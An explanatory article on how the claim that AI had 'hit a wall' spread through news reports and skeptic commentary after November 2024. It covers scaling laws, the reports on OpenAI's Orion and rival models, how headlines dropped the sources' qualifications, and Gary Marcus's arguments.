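# How the claim that AI had "hit a wall" spread through the press and skeptic commentary after November 2024

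## What scaling means, and who spoke of a wall before November 2024

Journalists and researchers say that artificial intelligence is "hitting a wall" when they mean that it has stopped improving, or soon will, because the method behind its recent gains no longer works. The phrase reached a wide public in November 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that new models at leading AI laboratories were improving less than their makers had hoped. By then, people had been using it for more than six years, about several technologies and in several senses. Its meaning in a given article depends on which part of the process of improving language models the writer thinks has stalled.

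### How language models improve

A large language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of development, the model processes a huge body of text and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Scaling means improving such models by adding parameters, data and computing power, or "compute". Looking back, the software developer Simon Willison described the previous year's belief as a recipe: "keep dumping in more data and parameters and training time" (Willison, 2024).

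Researchers track pretraining with a number called the loss, which measures prediction error, so lower is better. They take the probability the model gave to each correct next token, compute its negative logarithm, and average the results. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.67 corresponds to about 7%.

A scaling law is an observed relationship between a model's loss and its size, data and training compute. The best-known example comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss on web text the models had not seen. The loss fell smoothly as size, data or compute increased, as long as the other two were not limiting it. When the model was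 the best size for the amount of compute used, C, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05).

Such a curve lets a laboratory estimate how well a large model will perform before paying to train it. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. It fitted a curve to models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal collection of code, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

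Developers can use compute for more than pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models that learn, through reinforcement learning (training by reward), to work through a problem at length before answering. A developer can also get better answers from such a model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which is called inference scaling or test-time compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Accuracy rises in a straight line with both training compute and compute used when answering, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute.

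### Why the returns always diminish

Pretraining has the same property. With an exponent of −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Suppose a model starts at a loss of 3:

| Training compute | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3.00 | – |
| 10 units | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 units | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 units | 2.12 | 0.26 |

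The last step adds 900 units of compute, compared with 9 for the first, but brings a smaller improvement. Forethought points out that halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, roughly a factor of a million. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* surveys the later literature and finds that nearly all studies also get a small exponent, about 0.05, when they fit this simple kind of curve.

A fuller version of the law adds a floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the textbook form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the floor and only the second term shrinks as compute grows. It treats the formula as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, so a good fit over the measured range does not guarantee that the trend continues beyond it. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their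 range, but wrote that performance must eventually flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

Even if each extra dollar bought little progress, models still improved quickly because spending grew quickly too. According to *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. On the 2020 curve, multiplying compute by 70 cuts the loss by about 19%, and each cut came with a jump in ability that any user could notice. Forethought also cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, that training compute grew about fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year.

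A report of "diminishing returns" is therefore ambiguous. In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner, in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, compared a language model to a student who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics books and then reads a hundred more. Sumner doubted that the student would know even twice as much economics, and he took Bloomberg's report of diminishing returns at three AI companies as support for his view. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about scaling for years, replied in the comments that everybody in the field already knew this. He said that returns had diminished from the start, that researchers had measured by how much, and that laboratories had designed their models around the measurements. The rumors interested him because they seemed to describe something worse than the predicted curve. His later *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*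 defined the phrase in that narrower sense, as results below what the known power laws predict.

The 2020 paper contains a version of this distinction. Kaplan and colleagues used "diminishing returns" only for the case in which a developer enlarges the model without adding enough data, or the reverse, so that improvement falls short of the power law. (By their estimate, a model eight times larger needs about five times the data.) If a news story mentions diminishing returns without a curve to compare them with, readers cannot tell an ordinary result from a bad one. Gwern wrote that subtle and even disappointing gains would be no surprise if a successor to GPT-4 had only ten times as much compute.

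### Four claims that share one word

Writers who say that AI has hit a wall have made at least four different claims.

- The pretraining claim is that larger pretraining runs now bring smaller gains than before. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, offers an example: AI companies kept enlarging their models after GPT-4 and "saw diminishing returns in capability gains".
- The progress claim is that AI capabilities as a whole have slowed or stopped improving. Bill Gates made a version of it in 2023, when he said, according to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*, that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau.
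- The limits claim is that scaled-up language models cannot reach reliable reasoning, or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work), without different methods. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same argument about an earlier generation of systems. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, argued that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, needs other techniques beside it to get to AGI.
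- The cost claim is that further scaling will not repay its expense. Jérôme Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, came close to it when he told an audience, as VentureBeat (2019) reported, that companies were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Pesenti said in the same talk that more compute still brought gains, so his worry about cost did not depend on the pretraining claim. If pretraining slows but inference scaling or better algorithms make up the difference, the pretraining claim is right and the progress claim is wrong. The limits claim is compatible with years of rapid improvement, provided that the improvement stops short of reliable reasoning, so a single impressive or disappointing model does little to settle it.

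The cost claim depends on what the gains are worth, which loss curves don't measure. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, saw early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the drive for ever-larger models. For instance, developers preferred to download mid-sized models even when the same providers offered larger ones for free. CSET also said that shrinking performance gains might still justify their rising cost. A small improvement can be valuable if it makes a system reliable enough to use.

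### The phrase from 2012 to 2023

Marcus is the person most closely tied to the phrase. His doubts go back to November 2012, when he wrote that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines", a line he later quoted in Nautilus. In the first section heading of his January 2018 paper, he asked whether deep learning was approaching a wall, and he answered that it "may well be".

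Marcus wrote that paper two years before the scaling laws for language models were published, so its evidence concerned image classifiers, game-playing programs and reading-comprehension systems. For example, researchers at the company Vicarious tested a program that had learned the brick-breaking game Breakout and showed that it failed after small changes, such as a shift in the height of the paddle. Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus concluded that such systems learn superficial patterns and generalize badly outside their training data. He did not predict that research would halt, and wrote that deep learning was unlikely to disappear and should not.

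Marcus used a December 2017 remark by François Chollet, a Google engineer, as an epigraph. Chollet thought the field had entered "diminishing returns territory" for most of the problems deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech. This was a claim about progress, but only on those problems.

The press took up the paper at once. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) emphasized Marcus's warning that overselling could bring another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest in the field fall. Later that year, the physicist Mark Buchanan wrote a Bloomberg View column titled *Artificial Intelligence Research Might Have Hit a Wall*. Marcus had written that deep learning might be approaching a wall, while Buchanan's headline suggested that AI research might already have hit one. Buchanan also combined two separate arguments, using Marcus's list of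 limitations to explain Chollet's observation that research progress had been slowing for several years. Six years later, claims about limits were again used to explain a slowdown, on a larger scale.

Pesenti's complaint was about cost. In July 2019, at the VentureBeat event, he cited an OpenAI analysis that put growth in the compute behind the most advanced systems at tenfold a year since 2012. He said companies would keep using more compute, but growth would slow because "you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year". That December he told Wired that the field would soon "hit the wall", and Mic repeated the remark in an article headlined *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*. The headline is a much broader claim than his July complaint, in which bigger experiments still worked and the only problem was their cost.

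The July statement has held up well as a forecast about compute. Epoch AI later estimated annual growth at fourfold, well below tenfold, if the two figures are comparable. Yet fourfold growth was enough to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so readers who took Pesenti to mean that progress was about to stop would have been wrong.

Gwern recalled in his comments on Econlib that between 2020 and 2022 it was popular to say that developers had used up all the text there was and that scaling had therefore hit a wall. He thought this plainly wrong at the time. Many people mistook Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the whole internet, although it excludes Twitter. Developers reported training on a few million books, while he estimated that Google Books holds closer to a few hundred million. They had not yet tried hard to find or commission text, because free text had been so easy to get. Marcus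 gave the phrase its most famous form in March 2022, in the title of his Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

Gates made the remark in an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, seven months after the release of GPT-4. Woznicki, in *ChatGPT-5 wouldn't be a revolution*, dates it to October 2023 and gives it as "we have reached a plateau". English-speaking readers know the sentence mostly through such retellings, which tend to leave out his hedges. By The Decoder's account, Gates said that he could be wrong and that many good people at OpenAI, including Sam Altman, expected GPT-5 to be significantly better than GPT-4. He also expected AI systems to become cheaper and more reliable within two to five years. He had misjudged scaling before, when he doubted that OpenAI's approach would scale without explicit symbolic logic, until the company persuaded him otherwise.

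### What people expected of GPT-4's successor

Through 2024 the argument centered on GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. In March Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the standard for it in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" relative to where the company needed to get, and that he expected the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to equal the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (Fortune, 2024). In April Marcus argued the opposite in a post titled *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*.

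By autumn, Anthropic and Google had not released the expected updates to their largest models, Opus 3.5 and Ultra 1.5. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* describes how these missing releases led many people, including its author, to wonder about the scaling laws before any newspaper reported trouble. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2024) wrote that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all said "without hesitation" in recent months that AI development was not plateauing, but added that they would say so regardless.

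OpenAI's candidate was a model code-named Orion. The company finished a first round of training in September 2024 and hoped Orion would significantly surpass earlier models, according to the Bloomberg report that Sumner quoted. When The Information wrote about Orion in November, it compared the model with Altman's yardstick, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That jump had taken about 70 times the compute. To repeat it by scaling alone, OpenAI would have needed to multiply compute by about 70 again, which on the 2020 curve would have cut the loss by a further 19%. Ten times the compute would have cut it by 11%. Gwern suspected that a shortage of sufficiently large data centers had kept every laboratory from attempting the bigger step.

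## How three news reports became a story about a wall

The first sign that month came from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. On a podcast released on November 5, he said that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had been far ahead of its rivals two years earlier, but that six models now performed about equally well and were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities" (Observer, 2024).

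Six similar models are weak evidence of a ceiling, because rivals can catch up with a leader that is still improving, as well as one that has stalled. Time reported a more direct remark by the founders of Andreessen's firm, that extra computing power no longer brought the same "intelligence improvements", which is a version of the pretraining claim. The firm had invested in AI laboratories, so Andreessen may have known more than the public did, but he made his remark about the six models openly, and those models already existed. In a February 2025 essay for Fortune, Marcus nevertheless counted that remark among the "industry leaks" that he said gave the first signs of a wall.

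Some journalists were expecting bad news before any of the three reports appeared. The Decoder had already run an article about Google's next Gemini model with "LLM stagnation thesis" in its headline. The article listed Gates's modest hopes for GPT-5 among the signs of a plateau.

### The three reports and their sources

The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology industry, published the first report on November 9. Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati wrote it, under the headline "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows". They began by reporting that the number of people using ChatGPT was soaring, but that improvement in the language models underneath it "appears to be slowing down".

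Most of the report is behind a paywall, so many people know it through passages that other writers quoted. Two newsletters quote it at length: Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, by the technology journalist Casey Newton, and The Obsolete Newsletter, by the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely. In those passages, the central statements about Orion have different sources:

- Orion was better than OpenAI's earlier models, but the gain was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The source was "some OpenAI employees" who had used or tested it.
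- Some researchers at the company believed that Orion was not reliably better than its predecessor at certain tasks. The same employees described this belief.
- Orion did better at language tasks but might not beat earlier models at tasks such as coding. This came from one employee.
- Orion might cost more to run than OpenAI's other recent models. This too came from one person.

The three reporters were cautious about generalizing from Orion. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI and Others Seek New Path To Smarter AI*, they wrote that Orion "could test a core assumption" of the field, the scaling laws, and that work on models after their initial training might yield "a different type of scaling law". They also reported that OpenAI had responded by setting up a "Foundations Team" under Nick Ryder to deal with the shortage of training data, and by training Orion partly on synthetic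 data, which is text produced by other models. An employee warned that the synthetic data could make Orion resemble older models in some ways.

Orion's progress during training helps explain the disappointment. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a digest by the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, staff told reporters that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. The full run therefore used four times the compute Orion had needed to reach that point. On the 2020 curve, four times the compute cuts the loss by about 7%, compared with 19% for the seventyfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The comparison is rough, because that curve describes models of the best size for their compute, and a model's size does not change during a run. Still, anyone who expected the rest of the run to repeat the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was expecting much more than the scaling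 law predicted.

Reuters followed on November 11 with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024). Hu and Tong cited a dozen AI scientists, researchers and investors on whether the techniques behind o1 could reshape competition between AI companies. But their account of trouble with large models came from three sources "familiar with private matters", who described "delays and disappointing outcomes" at major laboratories trying to outperform GPT-4. They cited five people on efforts at Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to develop their own versions of the o1 technique.

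Some of the problems Hu and Tong listed had little to do with returns to scale. Hardware is more likely to fail when hundreds of chips run together, and power shortages had hindered training. Such problems can delay a model, but they don't show that a larger model would be no better. Hu and Tong also reported that developers had used up all the easily accessible data, which could limit a model's quality even if training went smoothly.

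The word most often repeated from the Reuters story was "plateaued". Hu and Tong wrote that Ilya Sutskever had told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had championed scaling and left in 2024 to found a rival, Safe Superintelligence. Hu and Tong reported his statement without quotation marks, so readers cannot tell whether "plateaued" was his word. They also limited the statement to pretraining, which they defined in the same sentence.

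Sutskever's direct quotation is vaguer. He called the 2010s "the age of scaling", said the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery", and added that scaling "the right thing" mattered more than ever. This suggests he wanted to change what developers scaled, and it is hard to read as a claim that AI had stopped improving. He said his company's approach was an alternative to scaling up pretraining but declined to describe it further.

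Bloomberg published the third report on Wednesday, November 13. Rachel Metz, Shirin Ghaffary, Dina Bass and Julia Love extended the story from OpenAI to two of its competitors. In the full text, which NDTV republished, they relied on different people for each company:

- Two people said that Orion had not reached the performance OpenAI wanted. It was so far not considered as big a step as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.
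- Three people said that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations.
- Two people described difficulties with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. One of them said that it beat the older Opus on evaluations, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost.

Bloomberg compared Orion's improvement with the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a lower standard than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 used in The Information. Bloomberg's sources said Orion had not met even the lower standard, which makes their account the more damaging of the two, but the sources were describing an unfinished product. Orion's failures on unfamiliar coding questions dated from late summer, and OpenAI was still putting the model through post-training, the months of refinement that normally precede a release. Two people blamed the coding results partly on a lack of coding data.

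The statement about Opus comes closest to the narrow meaning of "diminishing returns" that Gwern proposed, because it compares the model with the performance expected for its size. But Bloomberg did not say how large the shortfall was or how Anthropic had calculated the expected result. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters gave a loss, a benchmark score or an amount of training compute for any of the models that disappointed insiders, so readers could not check whether performance had fallen below the predicted curve.

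OpenAI declined to comment to either news agency. According to NDTV's text, a Google DeepMind spokesperson was "pleased with the progress" on Gemini, and an Anthropic spokesperson called the removal of Opus 3.5 from the company's website a marketing decision. Anthropic also pointed Bloomberg to a podcast on which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described scaling laws as empirical regularities and said he would bet on their continuing but was not certain.

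Bloomberg's reporters also went beyond the pretraining claim. They wrote that modest improvements might not justify the cost of new models, and quoted Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". One of the original reports had therefore already combined the pretraining claim with the limits and cost claims before later writers did. Neither Bloomberg's report nor Reuters's contains the word "wall", so later writers got it from elsewhere.

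The Information then published a follow-up about Google by Jon Victor. Its opening relies on one employee involved in the effort, who said that Google had recently struggled to improve Gemini as quickly as it had the year before, and that its researchers were looking for other ways to make gains. Alex Heath of The Verge had reported diminishing returns at Google and other companies even earlier, and in *Is AI hitting a wall?* (2024) he recalled being the first to do so.

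### From news reports to headlines

Technology sites retold the reports within days. The Decoder ran a cautious headline, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, but the article's first sentence said that language model development "seems to have hit a ceiling". It also said that Orion "barely outperforms" GPT-4 and that the slowdown affected the whole industry.

The Decoder supported that broader statement with the Verge report about Gemini, a rumor that Anthropic had stopped work on Opus 3.5, and the shrinking gap between commercial and open models. It illustrated the last point with a chart of scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. This point has the same weakness as Andreessen's remark, because open models can catch up on one test even if the best models are still improving.

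A second article, The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever predicts a new AI "age of discovery"*, covered the Reuters story. Its full headline ends "as LLM scaling hits a wall", and it credits Reuters' three sources with saying that major laboratories "are running into walls". Reuters had written of delays and disappointing outcomes. Delays normally end, so "walls" changes the meaning by suggesting that the problem may be permanent, though many readers would take it as just a livelier wording.

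PC Gamer's *Open AI co-founder reckons AI training has hit a wall* attributed the metaphor to Sutskever. The text under the headline was more accurate: it limited his view to pretraining, explained what pretraining is, and described how models might improve by computing for longer before they answer.

Futurism, a popular science and technology site, went furthest with its headline, *AI Expert Warns Crash Is Imminent As AI Improvements Hit Brick Wall*. Landymore's article was more cautious. He wrote that models were "reportedly" hitting a brick wall, and that Marcus was warning the industry "could" crash once people recognized the problem. Landymore also noted that the reported trouble did not mean the end of AI, and that OpenAI's work on reasoning might offer a way out.

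Platformer ran a headline saying that AI companies had hit a scaling wall. Newton wrote the piece on the day Altman posted "There is no wall", which was November 14 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* He judged the reports about scaling laws technically accurate but easy to misread, because the development of more powerful systems still seemed to be accelerating. As counterevidence, he cited an experimental Gemini model that had just taken first place on a closely watched leaderboard.

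Lovely opened his post in The Obsolete Newsletter by treating Sutskever's comment as an acknowledgment that scaling had plateaued. By the end, he had narrowed the claim, concluding that the evidence pointed to a plateau in the returns to scaling up pretraining rather than a wall for deep learning.

The investor and writer M.G. Siegler titled his commentary on the Bloomberg report *The AI Wall*, but in the subtitle he called the wall "more of a temporary plateau". He wrote that all of OpenAI's competitors seemed to be hitting the same wall at once, although Bloomberg had reported on only two of them.

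### General outlets, columnists and policy digests

From November 18 the story reached people who do not follow technology news, through AFP, an international news agency whose articles run in newspapers around the world. AFP's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (Chapman and Pigman, 2024) described "a quietly growing belief in Silicon Valley" that the breakthroughs people expected from large models on the way to human-level AI might be slowing. The copy in Hürriyet Daily News did not mention human-level AI in its opening, so the sentence there is about breakthroughs in general.

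The next day, CNN published an analysis headlined "AI is hitting a wall just as the hype around it reaches the stratosphere". In the article, CNN wrote that "some of the leading language models appear to be hitting a wall". The article quoted all three reports closely and kept several of their qualifications. It also cited Andreessen and Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson. Luria warned that the largest technology companies might have invested too much if there was a wall.

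Coverage of a San Francisco conference shows how much the story depended on who wrote the headline. About 350 executives, engineers and investors attended the Cerebral Valley AI Summit on November 20. One speaker was Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to companies including OpenAI and Meta. Heath reported that Wang answered "Yes and no" to the question of whether AI had hit a wall. The subheading on The Verge read "Everyone in AI seems to agree that new models are hitting a scaling wall", although Heath wrote that Amodei had disagreed on stage.

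Eric Newcomer, the conference's host, covered it in his newsletter. The headline of his article, *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*, continued "No Wall on AI Progress Despite the Scaling Law Debate". The article quoted Wang's longer answer, that "we've hit a wall on pre-training". The two headlines could both be true, because one is about pretraining and the other is about progress as a whole.

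Opinion writers began to treat the slowdown as a fact and discuss its consequences. In *Slowdown for AI is opportunity for everyone else*, Olson (2024) rejected the industry's certainty that models would keep getting exponentially better, writing, "Spoiler alert: They aren't." She argued in the column, which the Taipei Times also carried, that a pause would give businesses time to earn a return on AI and regulators time to write better rules. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* (2024) also considered what a slowdown would mean for business, but its headline presented the slowdown as a possibility.

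On November 26, a digest on the website of Georgetown University's law school brought the story to a policy audience. In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks (2024) saw mounting evidence that the era of "explosive, exponential AI growth" might be ending, and devoted much of the text to earlier AI winters. His summary mistakenly puts Reuters's report before The Information's, says that Reuters had sources inside OpenAI, and calls Anthropic's model "Clyde". It also wrongly defines scaling as the use of ever-larger datasets, leaving out parameters and computing power. Sparks did report the optimists' side, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's statement that there was "no sign" yet of scaling failing.

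The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times published their own investigations in December, each with new reporting. Columnists went further. On December 20, a writer in Advisor Perspectives (2024), a site for financial advisers, called AI progress "almost certain to slow, possibly to a crawl". The day before, about six weeks after the first report, Willison described a "new dominant narrative" that model scaling was dead, in a summary of an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl.

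The table compares the wording of some of these articles and a December digest by Digital Watch, a technology policy site. The examples illustrate different kinds of headline but cannot show how common each was.

| Date | Outlet | Headline or opening words | Claim in those words | What the text adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Nov. 9 | The Decoder | Development "seems to have hit a ceiling" | Progress | o1 may open a new way to scale |
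| After Nov. 11 | The Decoder | "LLM scaling hits a wall" | Pretraining | Laboratories are turning to inference scaling |
| After Nov. 11 | PC Gamer | "AI training has hit a wall" | Pretraining | Models can improve by computing for longer |
| Mid-November | Landymore, Futurism | "AI Improvements Hit Brick Wall" | Progress; "Crash Is Imminent" adds cost | The industry "could" crash |
| Nov. 14 | Platformer | "AI companies hit a scaling wall" | Pretraining | More powerful systems keep arriving |
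| Nov. 18 | Chapman and Pigman, AFP | "Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?" | Progress, as a question | Critics add the limits claim |
| Nov. 19 | CNN | "AI is hitting a wall" | Progress | "Some" models "appear to be" hitting it; cost |
| Nov. 22 | Heath, The Verge | "Is AI hitting a wall?" | Progress, as a question | Diminishing returns from training |
| Nov. 22 | Olson, Bloomberg Opinion | "Slowdown for AI" | Progress | States the slowdown as fact |
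| Nov. 26 | Tech Brew | "Top AI models may have hit a wall" | Progress, hedged | Diminishing returns on training |
| Nov. 26 | Sparks, Georgetown | "Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown" | Progress | A possible AI winter; cost |
| December or later | Digital Watch's *AI progress may be in decline, warns Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis* | "AI progress may be in decline" | Progress | Progress "may be slowing" for lack of data |

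### How the story changed

The claim about Orion's coding ability lost its qualifications as other outlets repeated it. The Information had attributed it to a single employee, who thought Orion might not outperform earlier models at coding. The Decoder cited "sources" and wrote that Orion did not consistently beat its predecessor in areas like programming. Landymore wrote that there might be no improvement at all in areas like coding. DevX's *OpenAI develops new strategies amid AI slowdown* reversed the claim, reporting that Orion was expected to be "reliably better" at coding.

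Other writers dropped different qualifications from the same report. Sparks wrote in his introduction that Orion was not reliably better than GPT-4, and mentioned only further down that this applied to certain tasks. Persuasion's later essay *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?* describes the modest improvement as something OpenAI itself "discovered" in November 2024, but the report had presented it as the view of some employees.

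Sutskever's remark lost its reference to pretraining in the same way. Landymore wrote that, according to Sutskever, improvements from "scaling up AI models" had plateaued. That wording would also cover inference scaling, which the Reuters story had presented as the way forward. Readers who saw only this version would reasonably have concluded that a founder of OpenAI thought AI progress as a whole had stalled.

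Retelling also made the evidence look more plentiful than it was. The Information's follow-up opened with an employee, who said that gains were coming more slowly than the year before. *Google Shifts AI Strategy Amid Gemini Performance Challenges* (Clarke, 2024) doesn't mention the employee and begins with "recent reports" that Gemini is "failing to achieve performance gains". DeepLearning.AI's *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* attributed the whole story to what employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had "told multiple publications", but Bloomberg's account of disappointing evaluations at Anthropic came from one person.

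The Information spoke to OpenAI employees and Bloomberg to people familiar with Orion. Because the sources were anonymous, readers could not tell whether the two outlets had spoken to some of the same people, so they could not assume that three reports meant three separate groups of witnesses. CNN's article presented Andreessen's remark alongside the reports as further support, though he was talking about models already on sale, not unreleased ones.

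Even careful articles sometimes carried headlines that the text did not support. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* has a subtitle about scaling laws that "break down", but its editors wrote at the end that the curves "may be flattening" and that they did not see overall progress slowing. Futurism wrote "Crash Is Imminent" in its headline but only "could" in the article. People who read only the headlines would have missed the difference.

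Finally, reporters could not interview the anonymous insiders about what their disappointment meant, so they asked outside experts, many of them longtime critics. Futurism, AFP and CNN all quoted Marcus. The overlapping wording shows that they drew on the same Substack post from that month, in which he called it a fantasy that scaling would turn language models into AGI and predicted that the economics would be grim. Chapman and Pigman also quoted Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, who said that the pursuit of AGI had "always been unrealistic". The articles thus combined leaks about a few unreleased models with the critics' general theory about language models.

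Marcus worked to be part of the coverage. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, Newton says that Marcus emailed him after he wrote about the scaling wall without citing Marcus's earlier predictions. Lovely added a note to his post crediting Marcus with the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall". The expression had become so common that Lovely had not known where it came from. Writers in 2024 could therefore use the 2022 phrase in headlines without having read Marcus's essay.

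Besides critics, Chapman and Pigman interviewed Scott Stevenson, whose company Spellbook makes AI tools for lawyers and works with OpenAI. Stevenson agreed with the claim about pretraining and thought that relying on language data alone was destined to hit a wall. But he disagreed that AI progress had stalled, and credited OpenAI's shift toward reasoning with "radical improvements".

### What later reporting confirmed

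Some of the later coverage included new reporting that strengthened the pretraining claim. Bloomberg had already cited its own sources on Orion's shortfall and added accounts of Gemini and Opus. At Cerebral Valley, Wang said on the record that pretraining seemed to have hit a wall. His company worked with several leading laboratories, so he was in a good position to know. He also had a commercial interest in what came next because, as Heath reported, he told the audience that laboratories would need new types of data to build agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer.

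On December 20, the Wall Street Journal added details about OpenAI's training runs in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), which treated Orion as the project to build GPT-5. According to the passages in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, OpenAI had conducted at least two large runs, each lasting months, and had met new problems each time. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around mid-2024. This is stronger evidence of trouble than testers' general impressions because it describes specific attempts that went wrong, but it covers only one project at one company.

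The New York Times drew on a broader sample, interviewing 20 executives and researchers. In the text that Business Standard carried, it reported a widespread belief that the industry was running into a problem. It also quoted a prominent insider, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and had just won a Nobel Prize. He told the paper that "everyone in the industry is seeing diminishing returns".

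Hassabis's explanation was that companies were running out of data, which gives that ambiguous phrase a more definite meaning. Bloomberg's sources had blamed the same shortage for part of Orion's trouble with coding. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a shortage of data would push improvement below the power law, so if Hassabis was right, the laboratories were seeing something worse than the normal flattening of the curve. However, he was describing a general experience, and the article did not check it against measured losses.

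His warning also covered more than pretraining. In The Star's *Is tech industry already on cusp of artificial intelligence slowdown?* (2024), a reprint of the Times article, he advises the industry not to expect chatbots to improve as quickly as they had in the past few years. This is a moderate version of the progress claim from the head of a leading laboratory, since it predicts slower improvement but still allows for a great deal of it. Digital Watch turned the warning into "AI progress may be in decline".

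OpenAI released Orion on February 27, 2025, as GPT-4.5. According to Fortune (2025), Altman had announced earlier that month that it would be the company's last model pretrained the same way as its predecessors. OpenAI first offered it only to subscribers paying $200 a month because, Altman said, the company lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone else.

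## The skeptics' case that the reports proved them right

On November 9, 2024, the day of the first report, Marcus declared in *CONFIRMED* that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. He saw the news as the end of an argument he had begun in March 2022 with his Nautilus essay. He says most people who fought over that essay had read only its title, which is a poor guide to what he argued.

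### The argument of 2022

In Nautilus, Marcus described deep learning as a technique for recognizing patterns that works best where rough results will do and mistakes do little harm, as when a phone mislabels a photo of a rabbit. He wrote that it has trouble with "outliers", cases that differ a lot from the training data. For example, a Tesla driving itself failed to recognize a person who stood in the road holding a stop sign. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found similar lapses in GPT-3. When they gave it a story about someone who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die.

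OpenAI expected larger models and more data to bring better AI. Marcus doubted this, partly because Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predict words, and he did not accept that better prediction would bring "genuine comprehension". He also pointed out that scaling laws, unlike laws of nature such as gravity, are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law, a long-running trend in computer chips, arguably had.

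Marcus's point about comprehension is the limits claim, and it would hold even if the loss kept falling as predicted. His comparison with Moore's law allows for the pretraining claim, and he went on to suggest that this might already be true, writing that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited DeepMind research in which scaling began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that found larger models more fluent but no more trustworthy.

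As a remedy, Marcus proposed hybrid, or neurosymbolic, AI, which combines neural networks with the rule-based handling of symbols used in ordinary software. A rule such as x = y + 2 works for every value of y, including values the program has not processed before. His main evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players cannot memorize the map. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. But Marcus did not want to go back to symbols alone, which had done badly at recognizing images and speech.

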